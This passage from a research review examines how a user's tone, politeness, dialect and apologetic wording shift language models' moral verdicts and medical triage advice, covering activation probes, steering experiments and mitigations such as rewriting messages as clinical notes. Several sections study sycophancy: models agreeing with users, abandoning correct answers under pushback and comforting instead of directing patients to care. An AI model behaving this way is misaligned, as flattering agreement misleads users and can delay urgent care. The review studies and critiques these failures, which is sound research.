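| An added cue, such as self-blame or a friend's support | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice instead of a verdict | 55.0% |

The researchers attribute the effect of small edits to noise, because three runs of the original post disagreed in 8.3% of cases. But they counted a flip when one new answer differed from the majority of those three runs, which would happen by chance less often than a disagreement among the three. Noise alone would probably cause flips in 3% to 6% of cases, so the small edits may have had a slight effect.

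Besides changing the point of view, the retellings removed the forum's vocabulary, and the researchers adapted the instructions to each format. Since moving the instructions alone changed 22.5% of verdicts, we can't tell how much of the 24.3% came from the change in point of view.

The added cues are easier to interpret. In one post, a man makes tea for his girlfriend, who gets anxious after drinking caffeine, and asks if she is sure she wants it. She feels judged. The original post ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her. When the post instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models changed their verdict from nobody's fault to his. Across all the posts, lines like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

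The man's confidence afterwards doesn't change what he did, so it is weak evidence about whether asking her was wrong, though a reader might reasonably like him less for it. The models were gentler with him when he asked his original question, which invited criticism, than when he sounded sure of himself. This is a reason not to assume that models simply side with whoever sounds most certain.

### Politeness and rudeness

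Politeness has no bearing on the answer to a history question, so it should not affect a model's accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. It answered 80.8% correctly when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude. The difference is two questions out of 50, and another set of questions might well reverse it.

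*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout usually doing better with neutral or very polite wording than with very rude wording. Few of the differences were statistically significant. Those that were came mainly from philosophy and law questions, and none came from Gemini. The effects shrank for all three models when the researchers combined results across subject areas.

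A later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with threatening prompts. Its explanation, that a threat might make the model put more effort into its reasoning, is a conjecture. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22,500 prompts and responses in three languages and found that the effect of politeness depended on both the language and the model. The study scored qualities such as clarity and depth instead of accuracy, so its results don't settle the disagreement.

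We would expect conflicting results like these if politeness had almost no effect on accuracy and each study mostly picked up the peculiarities of its own questions, or if politeness had small effects that differed between models. Either way, the evidence doesn't justify advising people to be rude to a chatbot.

### How medicine differs

In the politeness studies, tone had little effect on questions with definite answers, which is similar to Xia's results for diagnosis. Wording changes moral verdicts more, as it does decisions about treatment. The shift towards "no" on undecided dilemmas also resembles the result of the ChatGPT Health study, where a friend's remark changed the advice mainly in borderline cases. Dialect fits this pattern less well, because a 30-point drop in hireability across 19 models is too large to be explained by small shifts in a few close decisions.

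The main difference in medicine is that a patient's wording can be evidence. "A bit tight" describes how bad a symptom is, which is part of what the model has to judge. In the tests outside medicine, "please" is no evidence about a date in history, and a defendant's dialect is no evidence of guilt, so researchers can call any consistent effect of either a mistake without arguing about what the speaker meant. Experiments on dialect can therefore show that models respond to wording they should ignore, but not how much weight a model should give to a patient's own description of pain.

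## Does a model represent the danger even when its answer misses it?

Suppose a model sends the invented 54-year-old to the emergency department after the plain report but suggests resting at home after the apologetic one. The answers alone can't show whether the apologetic wording kept the model from detecting the danger, or whether the model detected it both times but left it out of one answer. Researchers can try to distinguish these possibilities by recording the numbers the model computes while producing each answer.

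### Three readings of a changed verdict

The model may have no stable representation of the situation and may only have learned which words tend to go with which advice, so changing a few words changes the advice. Or it may represent the danger under every wording but not always use this information when it answers. It may also represent the speaker as well as the situation and weigh both, for example by taking an apology as a sign that the complaint is minor.

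| The model ... | Its representation of the danger | Its answers |
|---|---|---|
| has no stable representation | Changes with the wording, even when the facts settle the matter | Change most when the wording is unusual |
| represents the danger but doesn't use it | Stays the same | Change anyway, and may depend on how the model has to answer |
| weighs the speaker as well | Stays the same when the facts settle the matter, while its representation of the speaker changes | Change in a consistent direction for each style, and most when there are few facts |

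The condition about the facts is necessary because "a bit tight" can be evidence when a message contains little else.

One model may also fit different readings in different cases. In *BayesBench*, models could identify a patient's style without fully using it in their advice, so information about the speaker can go unused too. A model may also represent the danger and use it, but require too much danger before sending anyone to hospital. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about triage in general, saying that a failure may come from poor clinical inference, from giving the wrong weight to each kind of harm, or from both.

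### Reading a model's activations

A model turns each token of a message into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, using the activations of earlier tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Usually no single number represents "danger", but a combination of them might.

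A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a combination. Researchers record the activations for many messages that people have already labeled dangerous or harmless, then fit a weight for each activation without changing the model. The probe's score is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* is the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The score is about 0.73 when *s* is 1 and about 0.27 when *s* is −1. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that probes add almost no computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

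Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that can be trained without labels. It describes a model's activations as a mixture of many possible features, only some of which are active at once, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those features. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and often find a recognizable topic, such as medicine. The rebuilt activations are approximate, so some of what the model represents may not appear in any feature.

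### A probe that outscored the answers

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report evidence that a model can represent a danger its answer misses. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a risky combination of drugs. The model replied in prose, and a program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By this count, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). But linear probes trained on its activations separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

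Basu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and report a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But AUROC measures only how well scores rank the cases. If a doctor ranks 100 patients perfectly by danger, the ranking has an AUROC of 1. If 20 of those patients need an ambulance and the doctor calls one only for the ten in most danger, the doctor still misses half of the emergencies because the threshold for acting is too high.

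The 45% is also too low. In the prompt, a care coordinator had passed on the message, so the model often addressed its advice to the coordinator, with phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The program didn't recognize these phrases. A refined version of the program raised the share of hazards caught to 73%.

The probe's score probably exaggerates what the model had worked out. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases, so a classifier that could only tell the two halves apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also scored 0.96 at the very first layer, where the model has done little processing. Because the researchers averaged the activations over the whole message, the probe's input at that layer was close to a list of the message's words. This suggests that a simple classifier could recognize most hazards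 in this set of cases from their vocabulary.

A gap probably remains, because even by the refined count the model gave no urgent advice for 39 of the hazards, and the probe ranked the cases better than the difference in sources can explain. But the gap is smaller than 53 points, and this comparison can't show how much of it comes from unused knowledge and how much from a high threshold.

### Between the case and the answer

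A model could lose information about urgency while reading the case or while turning it into an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which, using the same 60 vignettes that had shown how much requiring a letter answer can change measured accuracy. They gave three small open models each case in a patient's voice, with and without an instruction to choose one of four letters. They then trained probes to predict whether the emergency department was an accepted answer. Some probes used the activations on the case text, and others used only those on the last token of the user's message, from which the model computes the start of its answer. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

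| Model | Case text, letter | Case text, prose | Point of answering, letter | Point of answering, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Urgency is equally readable from the case text under both answer formats, and the researchers conclude from this that the format acts mainly at the point of answering. But that equality was almost guaranteed, because the instruction about letters came after the case. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the instruction couldn't affect the activations on the case text. The researchers acknowledge this for part of their analysis.

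The near-perfect scores may also be too high. The 60 vignettes are 30 scenarios in two versions each, and the researchers tested the probe on one vignette at a time after training it on the other 59. The training data therefore always included the other version of the tested scenario.

Urgency was harder to read at the point of answering, but this was true for both prose and letter answers, so it can't by itself explain why the two formats gave different results. A low score at that point also doesn't mean the information was gone. In Qwen3-8B, the probe did no better than chance there, yet the model chose a correct letter for 45 of the 60 cases. Either the probe missed information that was present, or the model's last few layers retrieved it from the case text.

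A different kind of tool, which describes activations in words, gave similar results for Gemma 3 12B. In all 60 cases, its descriptions of the case text were mainly about medicine. At the point where the model answered with a letter, the descriptions were mainly about the multiple-choice instructions and secondarily about the medical content.

The clearest sign of a problem in producing the answer came from the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, which was right in 55.0% of cases when it had to give a letter and 71.7% when it could write prose. In most of the cases it got wrong only with letters, it chose B (see a doctor in the next few weeks) when the right answer was C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours). Shuffling which letter stood for which advice raised its accuracy to 69.8%, so it evidently could judge the urgency of many cases that it got wrong under the original lettering. The larger Gemma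 model did better with letters than with prose, so requiring a letter doesn't always understate what a model can do.

### Does a probe survive a change of wording?

A probe could help decide between the three readings only if it works under more than one wording. If the probe fails on reworded text, the model may no longer represent the information, or may represent it through a different combination of activations. The available tests cover truth, correctness or honesty, but not danger.

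Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) come closest to this question in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They paired 500 medical exam questions with a right and a wrong answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write each pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand, and casual online chat with fillers such as "tbh" and "lol". They trained probes on the textbook versions to tell right answers from wrong ones, then tested them on new questions in every register. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was on average about 0.10 lower in the other registers than in textbook prose, with the largest drop for clinical shorthand.

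That is a moderate loss, smaller than the losses of 0.12 and 0.21 from moving to questions from two other medical exams. The researchers picked the best layer separately for each register, using the same questions they tested on, so a probe with a fixed layer might lose somewhat more.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the information itself becomes harder to find. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, translating them into French or Spanish, or changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a probe couldn't score poorly just because it had learned only the original wording. The more unusual the text was for a model, the worse the probes separated true from false. This happened in all four model families, even for questions the model had answered correctly in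 their original form.

This is the best evidence here for unstable representations, but the instability seems to depend mainly on how unusual the text is, and informal text isn't necessarily unusual. Haller and colleagues measured unusualness by perplexity, which is higher when each next token is harder for a model to predict. A chatty message about a tight chest may resemble a model's training text more than Yoda's word order or a hospital note full of abbreviations does. Mishra and colleagues' results fit this, since the patient's plain language was the easiest change for the probes in three of the four models.

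Two other studies of paraphrase seem to contradict each other. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Manifold* that a few dimensions in a model's activations separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In Qwen2-7B, paraphrase accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in those dimensions. Zolfaghari (2026) found in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* that an "honesty direction" separated honest from dishonest activations almost perfectly on the original questions. On paraphrased questions, its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59.

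The two studies tested different things. Cho and colleagues made their paraphrases by adding openings such as "Simply put" and "To be precise" to an answer, without changing its other words. A patient who apologizes or plays down a symptom changes much more than that. Zolfaghari changed the questions more thoroughly, by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating them into another language and back. But the direction Zolfaghari studied separates two versions of a model, one trained further on correct answers and the other on incorrect ones, rather than truth from falsehood within one model. Such training leaves traces in a model's activations whatever the answers are about.

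Zolfaghari's result is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same study. In four of the five models, probes trained on the original questions transferred almost perfectly to questions on subjects such as college physics and world history. Those questions differ far more from the originals than paraphrases do, so something besides the rewording may have caused the collapse. Neither the 5.4% nor the near-chance scores would be a good estimate of how a probe for danger would perform when a patient writes "a bit tight".

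### Why readable information may go unused

Even a probe that detected the danger under every wording would show only that the model's activations contain that information. The activations have to preserve much of the message, because the model may need any part of it to continue the text. They presumably also encode what language the message is in and whether it contains typos, and a probe could detect the typos even if they had no effect on the model's advice.

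To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations towards or away from the direction for correct answers while it wrote. Its error rate was 52% at one extreme and 61% at the other. Random pushes of the same size made less than one point of difference to the error rate, so the direction does affect the answers, though not by much. Erasing the direction reduced the classifier's detection of correct answers to chance in all five models they tried. This shows that the classifier needed the direction, but not that the model did, because they measured detection and not the model's own answers.

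Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using the information about hazards to improve advice. One used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down. The others changed the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method at its best setting, with the same change to random concepts for comparison.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
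|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised in a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activations shifted at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: activations shifted at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching off hazard concepts did no better than switching off random ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Raising the autoencoder's features had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

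The last two methods did nearly the same thing at neighboring layers. Each added the average difference between the model's activations for caught and missed hazards. They had a net benefit only at high strength, and the researchers ran out of computing time before they could compare the best setting with adding a random vector.

The faulty count affects these results too. By the refined count, Qwen had given urgent advice for about 40 of the 79 hazards it was counted as having "missed". An intervention could correct those only by changing how the model phrased its advice. The direction from "missed" to "caught" may also have captured differences in phrasing, not just in judgment. The failure of the four methods therefore shows that these ways of changing activations are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the model's representation of danger has no effect on its answers.

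A model's final decision can also leave out information from its written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer care and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final decision didn't include it. A model can mention a step in order to reject it, so some of these may be errors of judgment rather than omissions. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) ranked models on several stages of following a patient over time. The ranking for recognizing evidence correlated at 0.53 with the ranking for working out the patient's condition, but at only 0.37 with the ranking for choosing what to do next, so a model that is good at recognizing evidence may still be worse at deciding how to act on it.

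Sometimes a plain question can replace a probe. Mishra and colleagues also asked the models whether each answer was medically correct, and the probability of "yes" worked as well as the probe. Cho and colleagues found much the same with Qwen2-7B on three ordinary sets of questions. The probe was far better only on questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions, where the model tends to be confidently wrong. Researchers should therefore ask a model directly how likely an emergency is before concluding that it has hidden knowledge of a danger.

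### Does inconsistency show a lack of understanding?

People can understand a situation perfectly well and still judge it inconsistently. So if a model judges the same emergency differently in different words, that alone, without evidence from its activations, doesn't prove that the model failed to understand it.

The philosopher Gottlob Frege described one way this can happen. In his example, retold by Wahle, three lines, *a*, *b* and *c*, join the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides. "The intersection of *a* and *b*" and "the intersection of *b* and *c*" refer to the same point but present it in different ways, called modes of presentation. A student can understand both phrases without realizing that they describe one point, and so believe something about the point under one description and doubt it under the other.

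Frege's point could excuse a person who doesn't know that "diaphoresis" means sweating, but not a model that can define both words. It is even less help with the apologetic message, because "Sorry to bother you" adds something about the speaker rather than describing the chest pain in a new way.

People can also see that two descriptions are equivalent and still respond to them differently. Many people do this in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, though they can clearly subtract 200 from 600. The doctors who watched an actress play a patient with chest pain are a closer parallel, because her manner affected their recommendations even when their estimates of heart disease were similar.

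So a model may understand the danger and still change its answer, though enough changed answers would count against its understanding. How many depends partly on what a belief is. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats belief as a pattern of dispositions. Roughly, someone who believes that a tight chest with sweating is an emergency will tend to say so, act on it, draw conclusions from it and be surprised if it proves false. On his view, people who fit only part of the pattern are somewhere between believing and not believing, and there may be no hidden fact about what they really think. He also includes dispositions to have certain experiences, which may not apply to a language model.

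On this account, a model that calls an ambulance for the plain report but not for the apologetic one partly believes that the symptoms are an emergency, so a probe can't reveal a full belief behind the mixed behavior. Jerry Fodor instead held that a belief is an internal representation that plays a particular role in reasoning and action. That makes probes more relevant, but a representation that never affected the advice wouldn't be playing that role. A high AUROC therefore doesn't establish belief on either account.

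The dispositional view suggests useful tests, because advice is only one part of the pattern. Researchers could show a model both messages and ask whether they describe the same emergency. They could also ask it to list the warning signs in the apologetic message, or to predict what might happen if the person stayed at home. A model that did all of this correctly but still advised rest would have a narrower fault, limited to how it gives advice, than one that also missed the warning signs.

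### Testing register directly

The studies of format don't test register. Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the case text the same and changed the instruction after it, and Basu and colleagues presented each case in one wording. Mishra and colleagues changed the register, but they looked for correct exam answers rather than danger.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared Gemma 3 4B's answers to the patient-style and original versions of each vignette, asking for a letter both times. In about one case in six, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A probe on the activations from the patient-style version could predict which cases would change, with an AUROC of about 0.8. That might mean the model represents which cases are borderline, but the prediction became unreliable when the researchers moved the instruction about letters to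 the start of the prompt.

A direct test would start with cases whose facts leave no doubt about the right advice. Each emergency would have a harmless counterpart, such as a 30-year-old whose chest has been sore since a hard gym session and hurts only when pressed. Researchers would write both in the same styles, including plain, understated, anxious and apologetic. "Sorry" and "a bit" would then be equally common in dangerous and harmless messages, so a probe couldn't use them to tell the two apart.

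The researchers would train one probe for danger on the plain versions only and another on all the versions. They would test both on scenarios that did not appear in the training data in any wording. If only the first probe failed on apologetic messages, the model would be representing the danger differently in those messages than in the plain versions. If both failed, the model might not be representing the danger reliably at all. A classifier that used only word counts would show how much of each probe's success came from vocabulary. The researchers would also train a probe to detect the speaker's style.

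The same models would also answer each message several times, both as a letter choice and in prose, and estimate the probability that it describes an emergency. Suppose the danger probe scored the plain and apologetic messages alike, but the advice was milder for the apologetic one. The researchers could then take the average difference between activations for apologetic and plain messages, and subtract it from the model's activations while it read the apologetic message. If the advice became urgent again, the danger score stayed the same, and a random change of equal size had no such effect, the speaker's manner must have been influencing the advice. If nothing changed, the problem would more likely be in how the model turns its estimate into an answer, although the intervention could also have failed because it was too crude.

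Outside researchers can do all of this with open models, but only the companies that run ChatGPT and Claude can access their models' activations.

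## Why do models respond to tone, and can training or prompting change it?

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and its sensitivity to tone could come from any of them. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it to imitate good replies to requests, and preference training shifts it towards replies that people rate more highly. The table lists four possible causes, and more than one may contribute.

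| Possible cause | What it predicts | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| In pretraining text, tone is a clue to who is writing and what comes next | Base models already respond to tone | Only indirectly, by comparing base models with later versions |
| Preference training rewards agreeing with users and matching their mood | The response grows at this stage | For agreement, yes; for triage, no |
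| Models infer the writer's gender, education or anxiety from style | Altering the inferred trait inside the model changes the advice | For other behavior, yes; for triage, no |
| Models represent emotions internally | Strengthening an emotion inside the model changes the advice | For flattery and harshness, yes; for triage, no |

### Clues in the pretraining text

Clinical prose appears mostly in hospital notes and textbooks, where tests and referrals tend to follow a list of symptoms. An apologetic message is more likely to come from an online forum, where the next post may be reassuring. A model has to learn such patterns to predict text well, and they could carry over into its advice. This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require changing the pretraining text and retraining the model.

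Tests of base models offer indirect evidence about why models respond to tone. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models to released chatbots. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence naming one of the options, such as "I think the answer is B". A professor's opinion already swayed every base model more than the opinion of a stranger who is usually wrong. But "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had at least half as much effect as the professor's statement. Similarly, a friend's "it's nothing" might shift triage advice partly through the words themselves, regardless of who says them.

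Yao and colleagues also distinguished how much a sentence shifts a model's preference between answers from how strong that preference was to begin with. The lead of one answer over another is log(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are their probabilities, and the push is the amount the sentence takes off that lead. The other answer can become more likely only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose apologetic wording takes 1 off the lead of "emergency department" over "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A model that started at 60% to 40%, a lead of 0.41, would now favour the less urgent answer, while one that started at 95% to 5%, a lead of 2.94, would still give "emergency department" a probability of 87%.

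In the experiment, the push varied much less than the lead. If tone works the same way, that would explain why triage advice changes mostly in borderline cases. A low flip rate can also be misleading, because the training after pretraining made the models' leads two to 20 times as large. As a result, the released chatbots often changed their answers less even when a sentence pushed them just as hard.

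### Rewards for agreement

Researchers usually blame preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for sycophancy, which includes flattering users as well as agreeing with them. Cheng (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings could therefore reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this mathematically.

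In the standard theory, training multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose an agreeable reply starts at 30% and a candid one at 70%, and the agreeable reply gets one more unit of reward than the candid one. The agreeable reply's probability rises to 54% when *β* is 1 and to 76% when *β* is 2. If the candid reply got more reward, the same training would make the model less sycophantic.

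Preference training doesn't seem to be the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy at each stage of training in three model families. The table shows the average across the families.

| Behavior | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
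| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The last row may matter most for triage, because it includes comforting the user and avoiding direct guidance. Both behaviors rose sharply with instruction tuning in every model family. A frightened patient who needs to be told plainly to call an ambulance might get sympathy instead. However, these tests used questions about everyday life, not emergencies.

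The middle row seems to conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues. Their base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version gave in more often. The kind of objection may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to reasons and citations. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, one base model, Llama 3.1, switched about half the time when the user named a different answer. Both studies found substantial sycophancy by the end of instruction tuning. In Yao and colleagues' data, preference training then made one model family give in less often and another more often.

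Preference training may still be partly responsible. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the instruction-tuning data came from larger models that had already had preference training, and those models could have passed on its effects. In the preference data, the replies that raters chose also scored higher than the ones they rejected on a measure of sycophancy based on the models' activations. That measure may partly detect warmth, since the highest-scoring data often contained words like "glad" and "pleased". Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and human preferences may help explain models' triage errors, but they didn't compare models before and after that training.

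### Who is writing, and how they feel

A model might also adjust its advice to who it thinks the writer is. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that models represent a user's age, gender and socioeconomic status, and that altering these representations changes the models' behavior. To show that this mechanism affects triage, researchers would have to alter the model's representation of a trait, such as education, while keeping the message the same, and see whether the urgency of the advice changed.

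Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested the role of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the results emotion vectors. They stress that these vectors represent concepts of emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything.

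They then added or subtracted some of these vectors while the model replied to users with doubtful beliefs. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the replies more sycophantic, and subtracting them made the replies less sycophantic but harsher. When one user believed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally suggested coincidence. It described the paintings as a gift when "loving" was added, and told the user to see a psychiatrist right now when "calm" was subtracted. The user's message was the same each time, so changing an emotion vector can change how urgently the model tells someone to get help.

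It is less clear whether a patient's tone can produce such a change. In another test, a cheerful user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, especially just before the reply, so the model was responding to the danger despite the cheerful tone.

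For another test, the researchers chose eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's. In one, a user with sharp chest pains was "sure it's nothing to worry about", and Claude began its reply by saying that it needed to be direct. Across the eight messages, the emotions active at the end of the message had little relation to those active at the start of the reply (a correlation of 0.11). This shows that the model doesn't automatically copy the user's mood, but it doesn't rule out mood matching in general because of how the messages were chosen. There was no plain version of the chest-pain message, so we can't tell whether playing the pain down made the reply less urgent.

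Models seem to acquire these representations of emotion mainly in pretraining. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that nine small models, both base and instruction-tuned, all responded to added emotion vectors in the expected direction. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports effects on reasoning and safety that rise and fall as the emotion gets stronger, so a more fearful message might make one model more cautious and another less so.

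### Rewriting the message in neutral prose

If tone is the problem, a system could remove it before judging the case. *Same Illness, Different Voice* tested this with 11 open models. Each model rewrote a patient's account as a clinical note, with instructions to keep every symptom, time and number and to drop emotion and metaphor. It then chose an answer from the note alone. The table compares this method with others. The "patient's voice" column averages results from two retellings of each case, one shaped by work and money worries and the other by family and tradition.

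| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patient's voice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step first | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Fill in a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical note, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Rewriting halved the gap and made answers to patients more accurate. The fixed form narrowed the gap just as much but made the answers worse for everyone. Judged by the gap alone, the two methods would have looked about equally good.

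One case suggests why rewriting can help. A patient with dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Eight of the 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical version, but eight chose a different dementia, known for visual hallucinations, from the patient's version. Those eight apparently treated the mention of spirits as a symptom despite the "not", much as naming an option made models in Yao and colleagues' study more likely to choose it.

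Some of the improvement came from restoring the exact wording of the exam question, which many of the patients' versions had changed, rather than from changing the tone. Rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points where the patients' versions already contained the original question, and by 5.6 points where they didn't. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones and came from a higher temperature setting, so voice may not explain all of the original gap.

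Rewriting also omitted some facts and invented others. The notes kept 96% of the facts from the clinical versions but only 81% to 84% of those from the patients' versions. About a third of the notes based on patients' accounts gave an age in years that the patient hadn't stated, and it was typically eight years off. Between 19% and 29% contained an invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose.

The apologetic message about chest tightness shows what a rewrite should keep. The patient apologizes twice, mentions that others have more urgent needs, and says "my chest is sort of tight, maybe 40 minutes now, and I think I'm sweating". A faithful note would read: "54-year-old with ongoing chest tightness for about 40 minutes and possible sweating. Onset on climbing stairs." It drops the apologies but keeps the patient's doubt in "about" and "possible". If the apologies had made the model's advice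 less urgent, giving it this note instead should restore the urgency.

A careless note might read: "54-year-old with mild chest discomfort for 40 minutes. No shortness of breath." The patient said "sort of tight", which isn't the same as mild, and didn't mention breathing. Inventing "no shortness of breath" is especially dangerous because it looks as if the patient has already ruled that symptom out.

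Deleting a hedge can do as much harm. Suppose the patient had added, "I think it's easing off." Recording this as "pain now easing" in a note turns a guess into a finding, and a model given only the note has no reason to check it. In the anxious message, "It won't stop" sounds like panic, but it also means the tightness is continuing, so a rewrite that removes emotion could also remove a symptom.

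*Same Illness, Different Voice* recommends limiting the note to values in the source and keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician. A triage system could also judge the note and the patient's words separately and act on the more urgent answer. That would protect against a note that leaves out a danger, but it would probably send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

### Instructions, labels and questions

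Telling a model to ignore the patient's voice is much simpler than rewriting, but it narrowed the gap by only 14%, mostly by making answers to the clinical versions worse. *SyPS* (2026) suggests such instructions work better on some tasks than on others. Asking for an independent judgment lowered the sycophancy score by 0.196 for statements with built-in assumptions, but by only 0.042 for posts by people whom a Reddit forum had blamed for a conflict. Paraphrases of the instruction had similar effects.

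Instructions can change how a model processes a text. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, placed different questions before the same stories, such as what the topic was or what emotion the text expressed. The question changed how small models represented the story, and reproducing that change inside a model moved its answer in the same direction. A specific question, such as which symptoms are present, might therefore reduce the effect of tone more than a general instruction to ignore it.

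Dubois and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried changing the user's sentence instead. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), they worded 40 debatable questions in 11 ways each and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question, more when the user made a statement, and the most when the statement expressed belief or conviction. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

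Part of that reduction may come from the scoring, because the graders looked for agreement with the user's view and a question doesn't express one. The topics also had no clear right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the new replies were more accurate. In triage, turning "I'm sure it's nothing" into "Is it nothing?" would probably reduce the pressure to agree. But it would also hide the patient's certainty, and someone who is sure nothing is wrong may need more persuading to call an ambulance.

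Labeling the speaker's likely style keeps that information, and it may have helped several models in *BayesBench*. But a wrong label could make the advice worse, and even a correct one can mislead, as "anxious" seems to have done in the rheumatology cases. A safer label would describe how to read the message, such as "this person may be understating their symptoms", without describing the patient's character.

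A clarifying question adds facts instead of removing tone, but the evidence that it helps is indirect. Asking more questions helped the models in Luo and colleagues' experiment recover withheld facts, but models can miss the decisive question, as they mostly did with the patient who had skipped an insulin injection. Asking also takes time, and some people won't reply. A model should tell the 54-year-old who has already reported 40 minutes of tightness and sweating to call an ambulance now, before it asks any questions.

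### Averaging and training for consistency

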